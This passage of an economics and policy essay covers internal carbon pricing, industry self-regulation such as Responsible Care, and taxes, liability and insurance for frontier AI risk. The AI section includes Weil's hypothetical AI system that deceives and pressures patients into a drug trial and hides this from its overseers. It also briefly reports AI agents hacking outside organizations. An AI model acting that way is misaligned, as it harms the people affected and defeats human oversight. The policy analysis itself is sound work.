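The $100 rate applied to about 1% of emissions. If Microsoft had charged the two rates on every tonne it emitted in 2025, the fee would have come to about $340 million, or 0.12% of revenue. At $190 a tonne, the harm from those emissions would be about $4 billion. Some of Microsoft's suppliers also pay public carbon prices, so the harm not already priced is somewhat smaller. Even so, a $15 charge was unlikely to stop a data centre that the company expected to be very profitable.

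Part of the latest increase is due to Microsoft no longer buying certificates from existing renewable power plants that would have run anyway. Critics had long called such purchases greenwashing (S&P Global, 2026). Without them, Microsoft's reported Scope 2 emissions rose tenfold in one year, which accounted for more than half of that year's increase in total emissions. Its electricity use rose by only 24%, so the older figures had understated the emissions from the power it used.

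Emissions might have risen faster without the fee, so their rise does not prove that it failed. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) estimates that without clean electricity, sustainable fuels and more efficient devices, the company's 2025 emissions would have been 34 million tonnes, rather than the 20 million it counts under its own accounting criteria. The estimate comes from the company's own model, which does not isolate the effect of the fee. The auditor Deloitte reviewed the main emissions figures for 2025 but not those for earlier years.

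### Do companies that use a price cut their emissions?

WBCSD's *Leading with Purpose* counts 1,753 companies with an internal price in 2024, 89% more than in 2021. However, Trellis reports that fewer than 600 companies told CDP in 2024 that they levied a fee, so most companies with an internal price probably use it only in calculations.

The median price has also risen, from $25 a tonne in 2020, according to CDP's *Nearly half of world's biggest companies factoring cost of carbon*, to $49 more recently, according to WBCSD's *Integrating climate with financials*. A quarter of companies use less than $20, and in 2024 only 15% used more than $130. The World Economic Forum's *State of Nature and Climate 2025* (2025) reports an average of $70, which is higher than the median because a few prices are very high. A price of $49 would change the choice of boiler, but it is about a quarter of the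 estimated harm.

Firms tend to set the highest carbon prices in sectors where doing so costs them least. Lyu and colleagues found an average of $118 a tonne in health care, compared with $32 to $42 in energy, basic materials, technology and utilities. A hospital supplier can adopt a high price without giving up much, while a power company with the same price might have to close plants.

Lyu and colleagues also have the broadest recent evidence on results. They compared 697 companies that adopted a price with 1,327 that reported to CDP but had none. Adopters' emissions grew more slowly over the next two years but did not fall. Companies with higher prices emitted less per dollar of revenue the following year, although their total emissions were higher.

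These companies chose to adopt a price, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the price from the effect of having managers who already wanted to cut emissions. For example, companies with science-based climate targets were more likely to adopt one. The study is also still a working paper, and its data end in 2021, before much of the recent rise in prices.

Some other studies are more favourable. Lyu and colleagues cite American research from 2022 in which emissions fell by 15.7% relative to revenue at firms that adopted an internal carbon price. *Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?*, a peer-reviewed study of 57 firms, reports that total emissions fell by "2.677 times" after adoption. That figure is hard to interpret because emissions cannot fall by more than 100%, and the sample is small.

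The prices do seem to affect investment. After adopting them, American companies in Lyu and colleagues' sample moved capital spending away from their more profitable divisions, and operating margins across the whole sample fell by about 0.4%. But lower margins also mean that competition will limit how far a company can go, as Friedman predicted.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's internal carbon price changes its decisions. An international accounting standard now requires companies that report under it to disclose whether and how they use such a price, and how high it is. A company can comply without showing that the price changed any decision. An auditor could sample investment decisions and redo them without the price to see which ones change. This would cost little and be much more informative.

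### Catastrophes and other harms without a unit

Unlike carbon, dam collapses and toxic gas releases have no unit that everyone accepts, and in most years there is nothing to measure. A company can still require an estimate of expected harm before it approves a project.

The owner of the chemical plant described earlier refused a $50 million precaution because it had only $2 billion to lose in a $10 billion accident. If the company made its managers count all the expected harm, they would buy the precaution because it would save $80 million. Under the residual-harm rule, the internal charge should add only $64 million of that, since the precaution already saves the company $16 million in expected damages. Such a charge can work even in a firm that could never pay its victims, provided the owners are willing to pay for prevention.

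The weak point is the probability estimate. If the managers put the yearly chance of an accident at 0.5% instead of 1%, falling to 0.1% with the precaution, the saving is $40 million and they reject the precaution. Even decades of operation may not show which estimate is right. A plant with a 1% annual risk has a 61% chance of running for 50 years without an accident, and one with a 0.5% risk has a 78% chance. Managers who want the project can therefore choose the lower estimate with little risk of being proved wrong. Judging by their own memo on PFOA, DuPont's executives might well have estimated the expected harm at zero.

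A risk budget avoids putting a money value on deaths or the loss of a species. The board limits the total chance of a disaster, and the company's units must jointly stay within that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5% a year and three plants have risks of 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The total is about 0.7%, so the company must remove 0.2 percentage points, wherever that is cheapest. This is a cap in Weitzman's sense, and it suits harms that nobody can price with confidence. The thresholds at which some AI developers promise stronger safeguards are a looser version, since they are usually based on what a system can do rather than on a probability of harm.

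A budget still depends on honest estimates, which the law can discourage. An estimate that an accident might kill 500 people would be valuable evidence for the victims' lawyers, so a cautious legal department may prefer that nobody write it down. A government could protect companies that estimate a risk carefully and act on the result, or require every company in the industry to produce an estimate.

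Insurers can also help check the estimate, because they lose money if they underestimate the risk. Suppose the chemical company buys insurance for a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion. At a 1% annual risk, a fair premium is $10 million a year, and at 0.5% it is $5 million. If the managers claim 0.5% and every insurer wants $10 million, the board has a reason to ask the managers how they got their number.

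## Does voluntary action by firms help or weaken public regulation?

When a company limits its own harm, it changes the chance of a law that would bind the whole industry. If the problem looks solved, voters and legislators may turn to other issues. But voluntary action can also show that prevention is affordable, and companies that have already paid for it may want their competitors to have to pay too.

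### How voluntary action can prepare a law

Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on the original factory's dirty process, which does harm of 30. Legislators don't know whether switching to the clean process would cost a factory 10 or 40. A ban would gain society 20 in the first case and lose it 10 in the second. The industry insists that the cost is 40. If legislators think that figure is three times as likely as 10, they expect the ban to lose society 2.5 on average, and they drop the idea. If one factory runs the clean process for a year at a cost of 10 and discloses its accounts, legislators learn that 10 is the correct figure.

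That factory also now has a reason to support a ban. It earns 90, while its dirty rivals earn 100 and can undercut it. A ban would remove their advantage at no extra cost to the factory, so the industry is no longer united against it. The companies that lobby for American climate policy, which tend to produce more green innovation, are probably in a similar position.

Companies' support for regulation needs some scrutiny. A company may ask for a rule that requires its own patented equipment when something cheaper would do. In de Bettignies and Robinson's model of regulatory capture, some companies lobby for inefficient regulation and then profit from being "good citizens" under it.

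### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how a firm can prevent a law from being passed. Citizens who want a law have to organize and lobby for it, and they do so only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. A firm can therefore prevent a campaign by cleaning up enough that a law would add too little benefit to justify one. This deters citizens by making them better off, whereas companies usually deter rivals from entering their market by making entry less profitable.

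The factory in the earlier example could remove 30 of harm in three equal steps, costing 2, 6 and 15. Suppose the neighbours could spend 11 on a campaign that would win a law requiring the first two steps. If the factory does nothing, they campaign, because the law would spare them 20 of harm. If the factory takes the first step voluntarily, the law would spare them only another 10, so they don't campaign.

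| What happens | Cost to the factory | Harm and campaign costs for the neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory does nothing and the neighbours win a law | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| The factory takes the first step and nobody campaigns | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| The neighbours wrongly believe it has taken the first step | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the second row, everyone is better off than under the law, even though more smoke remains. Friedman would not object, since the factory spends 2 to avoid spending 8.

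The amount of voluntary action depends on the threat. If a campaign cost 25, the neighbours would never start one and the factory would do nothing. If it cost only 4, the first step would not be enough to prevent a campaign, and the factory would have to take the second as well. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases in response to rising membership in conservation groups, which the study uses as a measure of the threat of regulation. But places with many conservationists may also have customers and workers who dislike pollution, so the threat of a law may not explain the whole effect. Some reductions need no threat. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case reducing it also cuts costs.

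The neighbours lose if they overestimate what the factory has done, as in the third row. Society can also lose when everyone is well informed, if a law would help people who take no part in the campaign. Suppose ten towns each have such a factory, and one town's campaign would win a national law. With no voluntary action, one town would find the campaign worth its cost, and the total for all ten towns, including that campaign, would be 191. If every factory takes the first step, no town has enough to gain by campaigning alone, because each considers only the smoke from its own factory. The total is then 220, so the ten towns together are worse off than they would have been with the law.

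Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. In their model, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no regulator is active, which helps activists and hurts firms, but when a regulator is active they do so to forestall its rules, which helps the firms. The same voluntary programme might therefore be welcome in a country with no working environmental agency and harmful in one whose agency is about to act.

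### Do people stop asking for a law?

The model assumes that voluntary action makes people less willing to press for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments that measured how voters, government officials and environmental activists responded to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. They reached the activists through the Audubon conservation society.

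Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, officials and committed activists less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. Because officials and activists reacted this way too, voter inattention alone does not explain the result. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that firms may be signalling that they are dealing with the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is therefore unnecessary. Experiments like these measure what people want after they hear about a programme, but not whether a legislature would drop a bill because of it.

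By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which public support for a law requiring a practice could rise after companies announced they were adopting it, although the effect depended on people's politics. These results may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who looked at demand for rules much stricter than what firms were already doing. The later studies asked about a law that would require the same thing of everyone. Voluntary action could make its own standard seem normal and anything stricter seem excessive. If so, its effect on support for regulation depends heavily on how strict the voluntary standard is.

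Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. An industry that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to bring all its companies, including those with the worst records, into one programme and to set requirements that all of them will accept.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started such a programme in 1989. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash, who has studied American trade associations, finds that they adopt environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

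The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme, called Responsible Care, a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output and had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The programme specified procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by redesigning a production line or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

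King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. They also tended to be larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox's estimates imply that the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

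The finding that Responsible Care members did no better than other companies is firmer than the finding that they did worse. The gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, although that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study does not cover accidents, which Responsible Care was also meant to prevent.

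King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A dirty company could join to look like the others, then point to its membership if something went wrong. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified problems of collective action in the programme, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names free riding among them, since each company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it helped to earn it. The association was also protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch can't solve their problem this way, because persuading the public that fish are plentiful does not give them more fish to catch.

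### When outsiders can punish

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American reactor owners set up after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than the chemical association, and they faced less competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant, also backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. This is only one comparison between two very different industries, but it suggests that an industry can police itself when a government agency is ready to step in.

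The chemical industry later made its programme stricter. Nick Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, describes compulsory compliance and auditing, and calls this remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report credits his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He adds that effective programmes usually rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The stricter programme is more credible than the original, but new procedures are not evidence of lower emissions, because an auditor who checks whether a company has a plan to reduce waste might still pass a plan that only saves paper.

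### The cost of waiting for a law

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita make a broader case against relying on companies, criticizing the idea that corporate leaders should weigh the interests of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. They expect executives to do little for anyone else when it costs shareholders money, because executives are paid largely in shares and shareholders can replace them. In 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued a statement promising to serve all these groups. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies that signed who had approved the decision, and of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Their main worry is that people who trust such promises will press less hard for laws that would protect them.

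An earlier paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), argues that governments fail too, because lobbies influence them and their power stops at the border. Investors, customers and employees may then want a company to act on their behalf. A coffee drinker who wants growers abroad to earn more can't easily pay them, but the company that buys the beans can. A company's voluntary promise can't delay regulation if no government was going to regulate.

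Both arguments depend on how long the law would otherwise take. Suppose a law would remove 20 of harm a year and would arrive in nine years. A voluntary programme removes 10 a year starting now, but delays the law. Counting only the harm, the programme does good if

harm it removes each year × years until the law > harm it leaves that the law would remove × years of delay.

Suppose a law that would remove 20 units of harm a year is nine years away. A voluntary programme that removes 10 a year until then removes 90 in total. Each year it delays the law adds 10 units of harm, so the programme is worth having unless the delay is more than nine years. If the programme removes only 2 a year, it removes 18 over the nine years, and each year of delay adds 18, so a delay of more than one year makes it harmful. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection therefore applies most strongly to weak promises made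 shortly before a legislature would have acted, and Bénabou and Tirole's reply to harms that no government is close to regulating.

### Telling the two kinds of commitment apart

A company rarely says it is trying to prevent a law, so outsiders have to infer its intent from the voluntary commitment itself. An independent auditor should be able to check the commitment, and should measure the harm as well as review the paperwork. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so an industry-wide body or a regulator should appoint the auditor instead.

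The results should also be public. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required plants to report their toxic emissions, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Checking whether a voluntary promise works may therefore require a disclosure law.

A company has to lose something if it breaks the commitment. Trade associations are badly placed to punish their members, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. Expulsion is also a mild threat because, as Nash points out, a company can benefit from an association's lobbying without belonging to it. A company can make a stronger promise by writing it into contracts that customers or lenders can enforce, or by agreeing to a standard that a regulator will apply.

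A company's lobbying is often the most revealing evidence of its attitude to regulation. A factory that has already switched to the clean process pays 10 with or without a ban, so it has little to lose from a rule that holds its rivals to the same standard. If it lobbies against such a rule, it may have found a flaw in the drafting, but it may also want to keep the option of switching back. General statements of support are much weaker evidence. Responsible Care's principles committed members to help governments create "responsible laws", but the association behind it remained strongly committed to protecting the industry from outside intervention.

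## Can taxes, liability and insurance make AI developers bear the risks they create?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, impose some costs that resemble a factory's smoke. For example, their data centres use electricity and water every day. The developers also create risks of harm that may never happen. A model might help terrorists build a biological weapon, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) might shut down a hospital's computers. A government can tax electricity fairly easily because meters record its use, but it can't measure a small chance of disaster that way. Most proposals for making developers pay for that chance therefore rely on liability or insurance.

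### What a tax can measure

A tax needs a base, a quantity that officials can measure and the taxpayer can reduce. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares possible bases for different AI harms. Electricity and water are among the easiest because utilities already record how much each data centre uses. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

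Each possible tax base has a drawback. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that customers pay a model to read and write, would leave out the electricity used to train the model. A tax on rented computing time would cover training, but a large developer could avoid it by building its own data centre. A tax on electricity would cover both, but it would also fall on a lot of computing unrelated to AI, and developers could move their data centres to a state or country without the tax. A uniform tax on water would ignore how scarce water is locally, as a single internal price would.

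Pigou's point about rivals who lose money through lower prices also applies to some of the harm that Faivre and Cen describe. If data centres push up the price of scarce electricity, residents pay more, but the owners of power stations gain what the residents lose. The case for correction is stronger when a utility builds capacity for a data centre, the data centre uses less than expected, and the utility recovers the cost from everyone else. Ohio's utility regulator addressed this without a tax by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a House bill that would similarly make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure.

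Accident risk has no such tax base. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe "inherently speculative". A government could tax the electricity or computing power used in training, but neither measures how careful a developer is. Suppose two developers train similar models using the same amount of electricity. One then spends three months testing its model for dangerous behaviour, while the other releases immediately. The careful developer would pay slightly more tax, because testing also uses electricity. The per-barrel oil tax that Shavell considered has the same flaw.

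Faivre and Cen suggest taxing developers' unusually high profits instead, but accept that such a tax would not price any particular harm. It would take the same share of profit from careful and careless developers. They also consider lower rates for models that do well on safety tests. This would reward care only as far as the tests measure it, and a developer could train a model to pass without making it much safer.

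The strongest argument for a profits tax is that it could pay for oversight. Congress gave the federal centre that evaluates AI models at most $10 million for 2026. A tax bill is also easier to pass than most laws, because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

### Liability in place of a tax

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability can make AI developers bear the risks they create in a way that a tax cannot. He contrasts AI with carbon dioxide, whose harm is easy to price by the tonne but hard to trace to its source. Officials can't set the right tax on AI risk because they can't tell how much one decision by a developer adds to it. But once an AI system has done harm, victims can often trace the harm to that system and the company behind it.

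Strict liability is the closest available substitute for a Pigouvian tax on AI accidents because it makes developers pay for harm that the government could not estimate in advance.

Weil argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worried that it would slow innovation and saw liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. If a project has large benefits for outsiders, Weil would rather have the government subsidize those benefits than excuse the developer from paying for harm.

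He also prefers strict liability to negligence. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent would compare its precautions with established practice, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer saves money by inventing a better precaution, even one that no court would have required. This argument is persuasive when the developer can pay for the harm. Shavell's model gives a reason to prefer negligence when the developer's assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm, because under negligence the firm can escape the whole claim by taking proper care.

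Some harms fall outside both rules. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model for anyone to use. Competitors learn from it, which speeds up the race between developers, and one of them releases a dangerous system too early. No court would make the original company pay for that accident. Liability also does little about developers in other countries unless governments agree to enforce each other's judgments.

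### Punitive damages for near-misses

The largest accidents are a problem for Weil's argument, because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little financial reason to prevent one. He proposes charging developers for the risk earlier, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much more. The court would then add punitive damages to the victims' compensation to cover the catastrophe that might have happened.

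In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a risky drug trial by deceiving and pressuring them, and hides this from the people in charge. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, which would be split among the patients as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million as well as the $100,000.

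That sum is right only if a developer that takes such a risk is certain to be sued for it. Many equally dangerous systems will never fail in a small and visible way, so the awards in the few cases that reach court have to be larger:

punitive damages = chance of catastrophe × harm ÷ chance of a suit.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, more than any company could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion per release. If only 1% of such releases lead to a suit over a near-miss, courts must award $100 billion in punitive damages in each suit to make developers bear that expected harm. The table shows what this means for a developer that can pay at most $20 billion.

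| Chance that the release leads to a suit | Punitive damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $20 million |

If the chance of a suit is below 5%, the developer cannot pay the full award, and the problem that punitive damages were meant to solve returns.

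Even so, the proposal could make a large difference. Without punitive damages, the developer would lose its $20 billion only in a catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 million. With punitive damages and a 1% chance of a suit, its expected loss would be $200 million. A precaution that halved the chances of both a catastrophe and a near-miss would be worth $500 million to society. The developer would pay up to $100 million for it under Weil's rule, but only $1 million without punitive damages.

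Those figures are based on the assumption that the same precaution prevents both small and large failures. Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if that assumption were wrong, or if catastrophes were likely to happen without a smaller failure first, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. One reason for concern is that a developer facing punitive damages has most to gain from preventing the failures that outsiders would notice. It might fix a model's visible mistakes and leave a more dangerous fault alone, or pay the victims of a near-miss to settle quietly.

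American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem, because the punitive damages in his example are 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. A statute that set the formula in advance might make a large award easier to defend, but it could not remove a constitutional limit.

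### Who would estimate the odds?

The jury in Weil's example has to put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, rather than 2% or 0.002%. He calls this a formidable challenge, but argues that every programme for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. He thinks a jury would be better placed than a regulator to make one, because it would act after a particular system had failed and could hear experts explain how.

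But a regulator often needs only a much rougher estimate. Suppose it is deciding whether to require a $50 million precaution that would halve the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 100,000, so officials who disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still agree to require it. A jury has to settle on one figure, and the award rises tenfold if it chooses the higher one. The jury also sees only systems that have failed, which may lead it to overestimate how risky they looked beforehand.

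Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, puts it above 50%. These estimates cover AI as a whole, and the chance that a single model release causes a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. In court, each side could probably find a respected expert to support the number it preferred.

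### What developers could pay

Ben Gil Friedman uses two past disasters as a guide to how large the losses might be. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Microsoft, which develops AI models, had revenue of $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. That is more than twice the damage from Hurricane Katrina, but less than 2% of the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic. Companies spend most of their revenue on running the business, so even Microsoft could not pay a year's revenue to victims and keep operating.

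A developer without an established business behind it would probably have much less money to pay damages. Investors may value its shares highly, but that value depends on expected profits, and an accident that led to enormous lawsuits would destroy much of it just when victims needed the money. A rich company can also limit its potential losses by developing its models in a subsidiary, much as chemical companies could after the Bestfoods ruling.

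Ordinary liability may work reasonably well for AI accidents that cost millions or even a few billion dollars, but no developer could pay the damages for anything like a pandemic.

### Making developers pay for one another

Ben Gil Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. He models this on the American state funds that protect customers of failed insurance companies with contributions from the surviving insurers.

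Suppose an accident does $300 billion of harm and the responsible developer can pay only $50 billion. Three other developers would have to cover the remaining $250 billion, with shares that depend on how risky each one is. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $125 billion, $75 billion and $50 billion. If the accident had a 0.1% chance each year, the three together would face an expected cost of $250 million a year from a competitor's model. A safety technique that halved the risk would save them $125 million a year, so they would have good reason to give it to the competitor for free.

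The American nuclear pool spreads costs in a similar way, but the owner of the failed reactor pays no more to the pool than any other member. Under this proposal, the responsible developer would normally lose everything before the others paid. Since it could lose only $50 billion with or without the scheme, its own incentive to be careful would not change. Any improvement would have to come from pressure by its competitors.

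AI developers would need a way to apply that pressure. Ben Gil Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, or to set up a joint insurer that charges careless members more. He suggests explicitly exempting this cooperation from antitrust law. Politicians may be reluctant to do so. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has rejected both an antitrust exemption and a role for AI companies in writing their own regulations.

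The method of setting the shares is a weakness. Ben Gil Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a developer's models, and its revenue from AI. These all measure a developer's size, so the formula wouldn't reward a developer for being careful. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies tend to restructure to get around thresholds based on model size.

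A $16 trillion accident would still bankrupt all four developers, and the scheme would also need to cover foreign companies and anyone who adapts a published model. It seems most useful for accidents that one developer couldn't pay for but several could, such as a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

### Private insurance

An insurer can demand precautions before anything goes wrong, which neither a court nor a group of competitors can easily do. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Under this proposal, a developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe enough or showed that it had the money to cover the risk itself.

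Insured companies may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Insurers can set premiums according to risk, inspect their customers, refuse cover to careless ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject, although he says it did not fund the research.

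Trout recommends requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, they would jointly own a single specialized insurer, known as a mutual. Competing insurers may cut prices and relax their conditions to win customers, but a single mutual would have no rivals to lose customers to. Because its members would pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would also forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owned and that covered nobody else, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself and no outsider would judge the risk.

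Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful. Their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws lessons from cybersecurity, where companies can already insure against the cost of being hacked. Trout acknowledges the sceptics' evidence, much of which Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham collected in earlier work. Some insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share. Others have encouraged customers to merely meet formal requirements, or to hide information that might be used against them in court, instead of becoming safer.

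A shortage of past claims would make AI catastrophes harder to insure than hacking. Cyber insurers can compare thousands of claims to learn which precautions work, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost none, so it would have to rely on tests, near-misses and expert opinion, as everyone else does. A single mutual insurer would not be tempted to underprice risk to win business, but it would have the same shortage of evidence.

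The insurer can also lose only as much as its policy covers. Suppose private insurers sold an AI developer $10 billion of cover, 20 times what they will sell for an American nuclear site. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would add only $1 million to a fair premium, although the expected harm is $1 billion. An insurer with $10 billion at stake would still have good reason to inspect the developer, and those inspections might be worth more than the premium.

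### Government as the insurer

In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the government provide the cover that private insurers cannot. Developers would have to join, and each would pay a fee that reflected the risk from its own systems. In the $10 trillion example, the fee would be $1 billion.

A fee equal to the expected harm from a developer's model would be a Pigouvian tax on accident risk. The government would collect it before any accident, so the developer would pay for the risk even if it could never pay for a catastrophe. A developer that made its model safer would pay less. The government could spend the fees on safety research, which all developers need but none has enough reason to fund alone.

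To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. Trout suggests a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. In theory, this makes it worthwhile to answer honestly even when nobody can check the answer. However, honest experts can still be wrong, and developers would have a large financial stake in the result. If the survey estimate of the chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the fee would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

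Charging developers for a catastrophe that has not happened always requires an estimate of this kind, whether a jury, an insurer or a government official makes it. Liability for ordinary accidents doesn't, because a court can wait until the harm occurs and measure it. When the estimates are this uncertain, direct safety rules have an advantage, because they can be worth adopting across a wide range of possible odds.

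### American law at the end of 2026

People harmed by AI in the United States mostly have to rely on general law. They can sue a developer for negligence, or claim under product liability, which can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof that the seller was careless. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. But the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) reported that, as of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in any of the chatbot lawsuits.

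The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue over a faulty design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A business that uses an AI system would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* adds that such a business could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, according to the Senate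 Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

In March 2026, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a much longer discussion draft, which would also make developers liable for negligence and for defective products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), if a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to show that a better one existed.

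Interest grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had hacked several outside organizations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. The next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the main federal law against hacking to AI agents. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply to anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

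That standard is close to negligence, so Weil's objection to negligence applies to it too. The criminal penalties might partly make up for this, even if the developer could not pay damages.

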